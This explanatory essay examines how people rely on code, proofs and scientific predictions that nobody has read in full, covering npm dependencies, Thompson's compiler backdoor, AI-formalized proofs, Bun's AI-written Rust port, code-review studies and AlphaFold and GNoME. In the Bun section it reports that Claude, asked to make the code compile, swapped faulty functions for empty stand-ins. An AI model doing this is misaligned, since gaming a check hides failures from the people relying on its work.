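A library is a collection of code that other programs can use. One of the smallest is left-pad, eleven lines of JavaScript that add characters to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. Given the text "7", the length 3 and the character "0", it returns "007". Programmers call this kind of description, of what goes in and what comes out, an interface. A programmer who knows the interface can use left-pad to number her files without knowing whether it adds the zeros one at a time or all at once. If left-pad's author switches to a faster method, her program will still work.

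In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas made this a design principle, which he called information hiding. He compared two ways to divide a small program that builds an alphabetical index. In the obvious division, one part read the text, another rearranged it, another sorted it and another printed it. The programmer of almost every part had to know the layout of the text in memory, and changing the layout meant rewriting nearly everything. In Parnas's alternative, only one part handled the layout directly and the other parts got characters through it, so a change to the layout meant rewriting only that part.

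Parnas wanted to make programs easier to change and to let several people work on them at once. He was hiding details from programmers who didn't need them, but whoever wrote a part still knew how it worked, and the others could usually find out. Left-pad is opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to a programmer who has never opened it, but she could read it in a minute.

### How far the dependencies go

She could not read everything else so quickly, because most libraries depend on other libraries. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped these dependencies in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, which held 676,539 packages in April 2018. The average package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but those had dependencies of their own. Anyone who installed it was therefore trusting about 80 other packages and the roughly 40 people who could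 publish new versions of them.

The five most influential packages could each affect more than 134,000 others, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of the collection. A package also runs with all the privileges of the program that uses it, so even a few lines that pad text with zeros could read the user's files.

Newer figures vary widely with what people count. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten collections. Projects averaged 83.7 dependencies in npm and 80.3 in Maven, which serves Java programmers, but 1.2 in CocoaPods, because Apple's own systems already provide most of what its users need. The Python average was 10.2. *PyPitfall* (2025) gives 129.6 indirect dependencies per Python package, but it covers a much larger set of packages and counts a dependency once for each route that leads to it.

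A finished application can contain over a thousand open-source components. Black Duck, which sells tools for checking open-source software, examined 947 of its customers' codebases. The average number of open-source components per application rose from 911 to 1,180 in a year, according to Positive Technologies' *Toxic Dependencies* (2026). These customers may not be typical, but few companies could read that much code.

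Even keeping up with changes would be hard. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that one new release of each of the 400 most popular npm packages would change more than 100,000 lines in total. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about seven weeks of full-time work to read them, and some of the packages would change again in that time.

### What people rely on instead

Programmers who don't read a library still have reasons to trust it. Its author has usually written tests, such as a check that a padding function turns "7" into "007", and runs them after every change. Thousands of people may use the library, and they complain when it breaks. A maintainer can explain the code and repair it, and a public history records who changed each line and when.

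Tests and users are good at finding accidental faults. If a fault affects one use in a million and programs use the library ten million times a day, it will show up about ten times a day, and somebody will report it. But a fault that needs a particular, very unusual input may stay hidden for years, because nobody supplies that input by chance.

Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. In 2013 its developers added a feature that could treat part of a recorded text as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login box, and the server would record it, contact the attacker's computer and run whatever code came back. Years of ordinary use did little to reveal the flaw, because ordinary users don't type such instructions.

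Information hiding made matters worse. Most programmers thought Log4j's interface just took text and recorded it, and had no idea that it might also run a stranger's program. Many did not even know they were using Log4j, because another library had included it.

Left-pad's code was correct, but in March 2016 its author withdrew it from npm after a dispute over the name of another of his packages. Zimmermann and colleagues say this made a large percentage of all npm packages unavailable, because they depended on left-pad directly or indirectly. npm restored it the same day. Growth in the number of dependencies levelled off around then, possibly because the incident made programmers more careful, but the average still reached 80.

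In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a deliberate backdoor in xz, a compression library, without having set out to audit it. He knew roughly how long logging in to a test machine should take, noticed that it was taking about half a second longer, and looked for the cause.

Such people can be hard to find. In Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*, Tim Mackey of Black Duck said that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of open-source projects, and that companies tend to choose a dependency once and then stop paying attention to it. More than nine in ten of the codebases his company examined contained components that were years out of date or had no recent development. People often have good reason to trust software, but sometimes they trust it only out of habit, so widespread reliance on unread code doesn't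 show that the trust is justified.

### Proofs as messages

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians rely on other people in a similar way. They describe a mathematician who has just found a proof and runs into the hall looking for someone who will listen. If his colleagues are interested, they put the argument in their own words, generalize it, connect it with other subjects and use it in their own proofs. De Millo and colleagues think people come to believe a theorem through this process, and that a proof by itself does little to raise their confidence.

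They mention two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who reached contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese team reconsidered its result only when a third group found another proof of the American one.

A formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, can't benefit from any of this if nobody reads it. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". He then knows that the program meets its specification, but not whether it is safe or what it will do in situations the specification leaves out. Real specifications can also be enormous. The payroll program for the French national railway had to handle more than 3,000 rates of pay.

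In 2009 a group of Australian researchers finished verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, using about 200,000 lines of proof for some 8,700 lines of C code. De Millo and colleagues had been too pessimistic in thinking that a verifier would always reject a complex, real-life program. They were also wrong to call a verification worthless unless people could read and refine it, because a proof assistant checks the seL4 proof and people don't have to read it. Leslie Lamport, who had answered them in a letter to the editor, later complained that they had compared reasonable engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

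Their argument about specifications has lasted better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and no proof can show that the formal specification expresses it. Log4j's developers wanted the library to be able to fetch information from elsewhere. If they had put that in a specification, a verifier could have certified the code while it still contained its worst flaw.

De Millo and colleagues also described fairly well how mathematicians make a theorem their own. With the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians began doing this only after the checkers had accepted the proof.

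### A backdoor that no reader could find

Even a programmer who reads every line of her dependencies has not read the code her computer runs. A compiler translates the source code into machine code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how someone could use a compiler to hide a backdoor from anyone who reads the source code.

The attacker first alters the compiler's source code so that the compiler inserts a secret password whenever it translates the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this, so he makes a second alteration, which causes the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it translates its own source code. He compiles this version once and then restores the original source code. People can now read the source code of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. But the compiler's machine code still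 contains both alterations, and the compiler will insert them into every new version of itself that it translates.

Thompson concluded that nobody can make untrusted code safe by scrutinising its source. He also seems to have tried the attack himself. *Trusting Trust*, by thaliaarchi, reports that he confirmed this, and that a colleague discovered the backdoor after noticing that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The xz backdoor was also discovered because someone noticed a small side effect.

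One defence is a reproducible build, in which several people compile the same source code separately and compare the results byte for byte. Dozens of people did something similar with the export of the Riemann proof. A reproducible build would expose tampering with a single copy, but it would not stop Thompson's attack if everyone used the same corrupted compiler.

David A. Wheeler developed a method for that case, called *diverse double-compiling*. Suppose you suspect compiler A but have its source code and an unrelated compiler, T. You use T to compile A's source code, producing a new compiler, B. The machine code of A and B will differ, because different compilers produced it, but they should do the same job. You then compile A's source code once with A and once with B. The two results should be identical to the last byte if A makes no hidden changes, but they will differ if A inserts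 Thompson's alterations and B does not.

The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. Even when it succeeds, it shows only that the machine code matches the source code, which somebody still has to read. The method fails if T contains the same trap, but an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in the same way, which is much harder than corrupting one. Mathematicians gained a similar advantage by running the Riemann proof through several separately written checkers.

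Thompson suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than to trust a claim that it contains no hidden trap. For the Riemann proof, that means trusting the people who wrote the checkers.

### Mathlib and "Mathslop"

Mathematicians have their own library, Mathlib, which contained about two million lines in early 2026. More than 600 people had contributed to it since 2017. As with Parnas's parts, people can use Mathlib's theorems knowing only their statements. Mathematicians review new material to make sure others can build on it.

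Early in 2026, an AI system called Gauss showed that machines could add formal mathematics much faster than people could review it. Gauss was working on sphere packing, which Hales had solved in three dimensions. The problem also exists in higher dimensions, where a sphere is the set of all points at a fixed distance from a centre. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice is the densest possible in eight dimensions, filling π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) recounts how she and several collaborators then solved the problem in 24 dimensions.

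Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. They and their colleagues wrote a detailed plan and many of the definitions that Mathlib lacked. Math, Inc., which develops Gauss, began working with them in November 2025. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Gauss then took five days to prove everything that remained. The team had estimated that this would take another six months. Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, starting from the original paper. The code grew from 70,000 lines to 500,000, and Gauss then shortened it to about 200,000.

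The team had very mixed feelings. Hariharan told Scientific American that they had worked on the project for two years and had meant to leave part of it for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux, who worked on Gauss, admitted that in their excitement he and his colleagues "didn't fully consider the consequences".

The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, calls the result a "200,000-line unaudited vibe-coded blob" and asks who would want to merge it into Mathlib. He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers, Mathlib, whose results people will understand, and "Mathslop", whose theorems will be known to be correct through proofs that no human has ever understood.

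He objects that the second layer is hard to build on. He borrows the term *canonization* from Alex Kontorovich for the work of turning a one-off formalization into general, reusable mathematics. For example, a one-off proof might show that 5 × 13 is a sum of two squares by pointing out that 65 = 8² + 1². This is correct but doesn't help with 13 × 17. A library should contain the general theorem that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares, and perhaps the definition of a norm, which explains it. Generalizing the result in this way requires changing the statement as well as the proof.

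Bessis makes a good case that 200,000 correct lines can add little to a library. But sphere packing is an odd example of a proof that no human understands, since Viazovska and her readers had understood it for almost ten years before Gauss formalized it. Mathematicians may have lost the reusable material that people would have written in the next six months, and what those people would have learned by writing it. They can still do the work, but Bessis points out that they would get little credit, because Math, Inc. has already claimed the first formalization. Something similar happened with his own best theorem. He announced it on a conference slide without writing out a proof, and later realised that he had removed other people's incentive to write one.

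Math, Inc. agrees that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story", and says it will help keep the code usable. The reduction of its code from 500,000 lines to 200,000 shows that AI systems can do some of the cleanup, as does the Riemann proof, which Claude and a few people at Anthropic cut to 76,000 lines. But shorter code isn't necessarily more general. A better test would be whether Mathlib's reviewers accept large parts of the code and other people then use them.

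In the same essay, Bessis imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars on a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, though he didn't expect exactly this to happen. Within the year, Alpöge released a proof more than eight times as long.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

In some ways people have better reasons to rely on a checked theorem than on a library. A library function can do something its users never asked for, as Log4j did, or it can be slow or stop working after an update. A theorem has no side effects, so once people have confirmed that its proof is sound and its statement means what they think, they can use it without worrying about what else the 17 million lines might do.

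The formal code still needs maintenance, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing and an old proof may fail to compile with a new version. Its author could probably repair it if she understood it. If nobody understands it, people can keep using the old versions of Lean and Mathlib or ask an AI system to repair the proof. The theorem remains true, but nobody can combine its code with newer work until the proof compiles again.

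Everyday use also exposes errors in ordinary software faster than in Lean code. Bessis says that ordinary software has to run and satisfy its users, whereas Lean code "never runs anywhere" and is kept in case someone needs it for another theorem. He exaggerates a little, because someone who tries to prove something with a bad definition can discover the problem. But a slightly wrong definition in a theorem that nobody uses could go unnoticed for decades, whereas a programmer would notice the same day if left-pad returned "070".

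Programmers can tell that "070" is wrong because they knew what the code was for before anyone wrote it. De Millo and colleagues insisted on this kind of independence, and held that a program matching its specification means something only if people arrived at the two separately. The Riemann proof meets this condition because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. If an AI system writes the definitions and the theorem as well as the proof, the condition fails, and a checker will accept the proof even if the theorem is pointless.

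The software comparison is weakest as a reply to people who regret not understanding a proof. People don't install left-pad to learn why adding zeros works, so they lose nothing by not reading its code. Programmers' daily use of unread code may answer doubts about whether a theorem is true, but it doesn't answer Maynard's complaint that mathematicians wanted to know why it is true.

A programmer who wanted to know how a library worked could usually ask its author, or at least read code that some person had once understood. No person has ever understood the unread parts of the Riemann proof. Software is losing this advantage as AI systems write more of the code that other programs depend on.

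## AI-written code and what its developers understand

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and many other programs depend on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, replaced most of its code with AI-written code that no person had read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he did it. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the AI model he used.

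### Half a million lines in eleven days

Sumner had built Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought translating them into Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

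He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he began translating all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. Over 11 days he ran about 50 automated workflows of this kind, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

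None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which Claude then worked through. When told to get the code to compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner changed the instructions to stop this. The version he merged into Bun on 14 May added 1,009,272 lines.

At an assumed rate of 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 1,785 hours, or 45 weeks of full-time work, to read the original Zig and about 3,364 hours to read the million new lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, or an hour's reading every 14 seconds. Sumner says he compared a lot of the Rust with the Zig himself but doesn't say how much. At 300 lines an hour, he could have read only about 79,000 lines in 11 days without sleeping.

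### What tests can and cannot replace

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript and check what Bun does, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were running. Skipping or deleting tests would have been the easiest way to get the new code to pass, but he reports that nobody did this.

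The tests and the Zig program both existed before the Rust code, just as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis existed before the work it was used to check. Where the tests didn't cover something, a reviewer could still compare the Rust code's behavior with the Zig program's. Someone who asks an AI system for a new program usually has no existing tests and no earlier program to compare it with.

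Even 1.4 million checks cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. For example, Bun keeps a list of long filenames, which had room for 8.4 million names in the Zig version. Claude left a placeholder value in the Rust version that reduced this limit to 270,272. The tests still passed, presumably because none of them used that many names, but Bun crashed on some users' projects that did.

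Comparing the two programs by eye has a different weakness, because a person might skim code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner says most of the porting mistakes came from such code. In Bun's Zig code, a check called "assert" runs in every version of the program. The similar-looking "debug_assert!" in Rust is left out of the version that users get, along with any work done inside it. One of these checks also updated a list that Bun used to reload changed files, so reloading sometimes failed for users but worked for developers running the debugging version.

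Comparing the two programs also can't reveal a mistake they share. Claude copied at least one counting error from the Zig code. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and that Zig version presumably passed its tests despite most of them.

### Defects found after the port

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and broke after it. His team had fixed them all. This is Bun's own count, and it includes only the faults that somebody noticed. The team also had a program feeding Bun's parsers unusual input around the clock. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

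Ordinary use was another test. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using it. Prisma, a company that hosts programs on Bun, had run into memory leaks and connections that didn't recover after a pause. It tested the new version on these problems and reports that the new version "handled them perfectly", though Prisma also has an interest in Bun working well.

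Later release notes don't show how many mistakes the port introduced. Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, but a project of this size always has bugs unrelated to a port. Version 1.4.2 fixed two more regressions, at least one of which first appeared in 1.4.1. Nobody knows how many mistakes three engineers would have made in a year, so it is hard to say whether 19 is a good result.

Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust port, because the translation follows the original closely. This is plausible, except where the languages differ in ways the team has yet to learn. But he also plans to rewrite the code gradually in a more natural Rust style, which will make the team's knowledge of the old program less useful. His argument also doesn't apply to new features written by an AI system, since these have no original that anybody understood.

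### Twice as many changes, and fewer people reading them

Most programmers change software a little at a time. They propose each change in a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

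By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI accounted for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

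The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times as the company grew, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human reviewer. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none, a ninefold increase. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Many of the others had a person's approval but no comment, so it is unclear how carefully that person read them, if at all.

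AI reviewers took over much of code review, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A person who reviews a colleague's change also learns how that part of the program works, and that learning is lost even if AI reviewers find as many bugs as people do. After an AI review, the author may be the only person who knows the new code, and she may not know it well if AI wrote it.

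The company's usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If AI-written changes had often broken the product, developers would probably have undone many more of them.

But developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The revert rate therefore doesn't count a security hole that nobody has found, or a clumsy design that will make next year's work harder. It may even fall because people are reading less and noticing less. The rate also stays the same if a company reverts two changes in 100 and later six in 300, even though three times as many bad changes got through.

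Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times in the study, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, which could be a sign of trouble. The study had no records of when the bugs arose, so developers may have been clearing old faults or repairing new ones. In a rough check, developers who made AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. This is evidence against a wave of quick repairs, but the check would miss faults that take months to appear.

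### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, directly tested what developers understand, which neither Bun's tests nor the company's records measure. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions if asked. The others could use documentation and web search, according to The Decoder.

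All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other parts of the program run. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI that asked them to find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which test the skill people most need when they supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own.

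Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and averaged between 65% and 86%. The best scores came from people who had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it. People who used the assistant in the other three ways left most of the writing or debugging to it, and averaged between 24% and 39%.

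The experiment doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got the assistant, but not how people used it. More curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions, and perhaps would have scored well anyway. The 26 people were also spread over six patterns of use, with only about four in each.

The main result has limits too. Participants took the quiz right after a short session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last through months of work with Trio. GPT-4o is also an old model, and developers now often give whole tasks to AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result isn't only about beginners.

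Other studies have similar findings but are weaker evidence. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates, in which those who relied more on AI learned less, but struggling students may have turned to AI more often. LeadDev reports less technical growth among recent interns at Infobip, a company that has tracked 225 interns since 2022, but much besides AI has changed since then.

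Some developers report the opposite. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI to do work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. These accounts are worth taking seriously because Shen and Tamkin gave everyone the same task, so they could not detect learning from work that people would not have attempted without AI. But people are poor judges of their own understanding, as the research on bicycles found, and the survey did not test what these developers understood.

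### Has anyone measured comprehension debt?

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that save time at first but slow down later work. Several writers have extended this to shortcuts in understanding, which they call cognitive debt or comprehension debt. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. By this definition, every unread library adds to the debt, even one that works perfectly and never needs changing.

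*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) defines comprehension debt more usefully, as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and change it. This definition leads to a testable prediction. Of two teams with equally good code, the one that understands its code less should take longer to change it or make more mistakes.

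Ahmad studied 621 diaries by 207 students over eight weeks of a software project and found students accepting code they didn't understand and skipping checks on it. The diaries are good evidence of how gaps in understanding might build up, but they don't show the later effects.

In a February 2026 experiment by Sankaranarayanan, some participants could use AI freely, while others had to explain AI-written code before adding it to their program. Both groups then did maintenance work without AI, and 77% of the first group failed, compared with 39% of the second. This suggests that understanding code makes a large difference when people have to maintain it without AI. The experiment doesn't show how either group would have compared with people who had written all the code themselves.

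He and colleagues cite a contrary result from Borg and colleagues, who had developers extend code that other people had written with or without AI, and found no sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. This is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't test comprehension debt, which concerns what the original team would have known if its members had written the code themselves. The developers in the study started out knowing nothing about the program, whether or not AI had been used to write it.

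Storey (2026) suggests that teams might require at least one person to understand each AI-generated change fully before it ships. This may be practical for everyday work. A developer who opens 44 pull requests a month, each of 61 lines, could read them all in about nine hours at 300 lines an hour, though a few very large changes would raise the total considerably. Sumner could not have merged his port in May under this rule.

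### Asking AI to explain the code

One reply is that developers can easily gain the understanding they lack, because AI can also explain code. A developer who has to change an unfamiliar function can ask what it does and why an earlier change broke it, and get an answer in seconds. She may never need to understand the rest of the code. Programmers have always looked things up, and the author of old human-written code has often left the company or forgotten how it works.

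This is a strong reply when she knows what to ask and can test the answer. If the AI system tells her that a function ignores empty files, she can run it on an empty file. The reply is weaker when she doesn't know there is a problem. The placeholder that limited Bun's list of filenames had a comment beside it explaining that it was temporary, but nobody acted on the comment until users' projects crashed.

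An AI system may also be unable to work out why a team made a choice if nobody wrote the reason down. Suppose a program waits three seconds before retrying a payment. The code shows the delay, but perhaps only the developer who chose it knew that one bank rejects faster retries. An AI system could offer a plausible but wrong reason, and a maintainer who believed it might remove the delay.

The AI model that explains the code can also become unavailable. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published by The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that US export controls made Fable, the model used for the port, unavailable for a time. Bun's developers could have used another model or read the code themselves, but a team that had never understood its program could only have used another model.

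Participants in Sankaranarayanan's experiment had no AI during the maintenance work, so the results can't show how much this matters. A fairer test of the reply would let both groups use AI at that stage too. If the people who had never understood the code then did as well as the others, comprehension debt would do a team little harm as long as its AI tools were available and their explanations were right.

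## Predicted proteins and crystals checked by sample

Whether a predicted protein or crystal is right depends on what real atoms do, so no program can settle it the way Bun's tests could check Sumner's new code or a proof checker can check a theorem. Somebody has to do an experiment, which can take months, so scientists test a few predictions and rely on many of the rest.

### What AlphaFold predicts

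A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids. It relies partly on evolutionary evidence, because two distant positions on the chain that tend to change together across related species probably touch in the folded protein. People can look up AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins.

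AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score is its estimate of how closely the distances between neighbouring atoms will match the real structure. Researchers treat a score above 90 as very high confidence and one of 70 or more as moderate to high. Because the score is local, a prediction can score well throughout and still place two halves of a protein at the wrong angle to each other.

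The usual experimental test is X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, calculate a map of where its electrons are and fit a model of the atoms to the map. They then deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Using a model to calculate the map can bias the map towards that model, which makes the fit look better than it is. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, therefore calculated their maps without the deposited models. They started from AlphaFold's predictions instead, so any remaining bias should favour AlphaFold.

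### Errors among confident predictions

Terwilliger and colleagues compared 102 predictions with these maps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the deposited models averaged 0.86 and the predictions 0.56. Part of the gap came from predictions that were right in detail but distorted in overall shape. When the team corrected the distortion, the predictions' average rose to 0.67.

They also measured, in ångströms (Å), how far each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its place in the deposited model. Two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

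| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row is there because proteins flex, and the same protein can take a slightly different shape in another crystal. A second experiment would still place 5% of these atoms more than 2 Å from their positions in the first. For predictions at AlphaFold's highest confidence level, the share was twice as high.

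The side chains, which stick out from the main chain and often bind other molecules, were less accurate. Among those with scores of at least 70, 20% differed substantially from the deposited model and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. Terwilliger and colleagues then checked the 733 amino acids that the original researchers had mentioned by name in their papers. Of these, 53 (7%) had incompatible side chains, so errors were no rarer in the places biologists cared about most.

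An error of 1 Å hardly matters for comparing the overall shapes of distantly related proteins, but it could mislead someone designing a drug to fit a protein's binding pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment.

In crystallography, the experiment tests a predicted structure almost at once. An X-ray detector doesn't record some of the information needed to calculate a map, and researchers often replace it by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's prediction worked as a starting point after every structure from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Researchers usually find out if the starting point is bad, because the resulting model doesn't fit the data.

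### A catalogue of 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's other large catalogue has had far less testing. Its system GNoME searches for inorganic crystals that nobody has made. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known ones, of which 381,000 remained stable when also compared with each other.

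"Stable" means that the atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming a combination of other known compounds. Suppose a new crystal has an energy of −1.00 units per atom, and the best combination of known compounds has −0.95. The crystal counts as stable until somebody finds a combination at −1.02. GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 entries that older databases had listed as stable.

A neural network picks promising candidates, and a standard physics calculation called density functional theory then works out their energies. The results go back into the network's training. By the end, more than 80% of the network's choices passed the calculation when the network had a full structure to work from. Because the calculation checks the choices, nobody has to trust the network, but the calculation is an approximation, not an experiment.

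Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted. That is a respectable test, because those scientists weren't trying to confirm the predictions. The 736 are about one in 500 of the predicted stable crystals, but this isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others and failed attempts leave no crystal to record in a database. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, also cites a group that used its predicted stabilities to make new four-element chlorides.

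### Are the crystals new, and would they form?

Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, presented the catalogue as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) disagreed in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They examined the first 250 entries in a public selection and ten random entries from the full list, which by then had 384,870, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful.

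Their main objection is that GNoME can predict an orderly arrangement of atoms that would mix in a real crystal. In one entry, terbium and samarium atoms occupy separate, regular positions. The two elements are so alike that they would almost certainly mix at random in a real crystal, which forms at high temperature. GNoME's calculation is effectively done at absolute zero, where mixing brings no advantage, so it can favour an arrangement that would never form. Once the atoms mix, the supposedly new crystal is a variant of a known one. Cheetham and Seshadri could match all ten of their randomly chosen entries to known structures.

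They also checked all of GNoME's entries, without reading them individually, by comparing their symmetry with that of known crystals. The two most common types of symmetry among known crystals account for about 16% of those crystals but only about 2% of GNoME's. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute most of this difference to the artificial ordering.

The 18,138 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium are unlikely to be useful, because people can obtain these radioactive elements only in minute quantities. Cheetham and Seshadri would call a compound a material only once it has shown some function, and none of the entries had done so. They still expected some of the 384,870 entries to be novel compounds and thought the underlying approach was sound.

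Google DeepMind replied "We stand by all claims" in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. The company pointed to the hundreds of crystals that others had made, and said that it had meant to put different elements into known structures. This is a fair answer on novelty, because a familiar structure with new elements can have new properties. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with crystals recorded since 1980 and found that only 3.6% used a combination of elements that had appeared before. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about disorder, which is that the predicted crystal doesn't exist if the atoms mix.

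Experiments on similar databases suggest that disorder is a real problem. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that three other databases listed as stable or nearly so. Three attempts produced new compounds with an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. In ten, elements mixed where the prediction had kept them apart, or the team couldn't rule this out. The team used only one method, melting the ingredients with an electric arc, so some of the compounds they failed to make might form by another method.

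An experiment, like a program, needs a specification, so chemists also have to agree on what counts as success. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and others re-examined the data and concluded that none were new, mostly because the products were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew. The Berkeley team later revised its count to 36 of 57 and explained that it counted partly disordered products as successes, so the two sides were using different specifications.

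### What 300 clean checks establish

Nobody can test catalogues of this size in full, but a random sample can put a limit on the share of wrong entries. Suppose someone picks 300 entries at random from a million and finds no errors. If 1% of the catalogue were wrong, each check would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, and the chance of 300 clean checks in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

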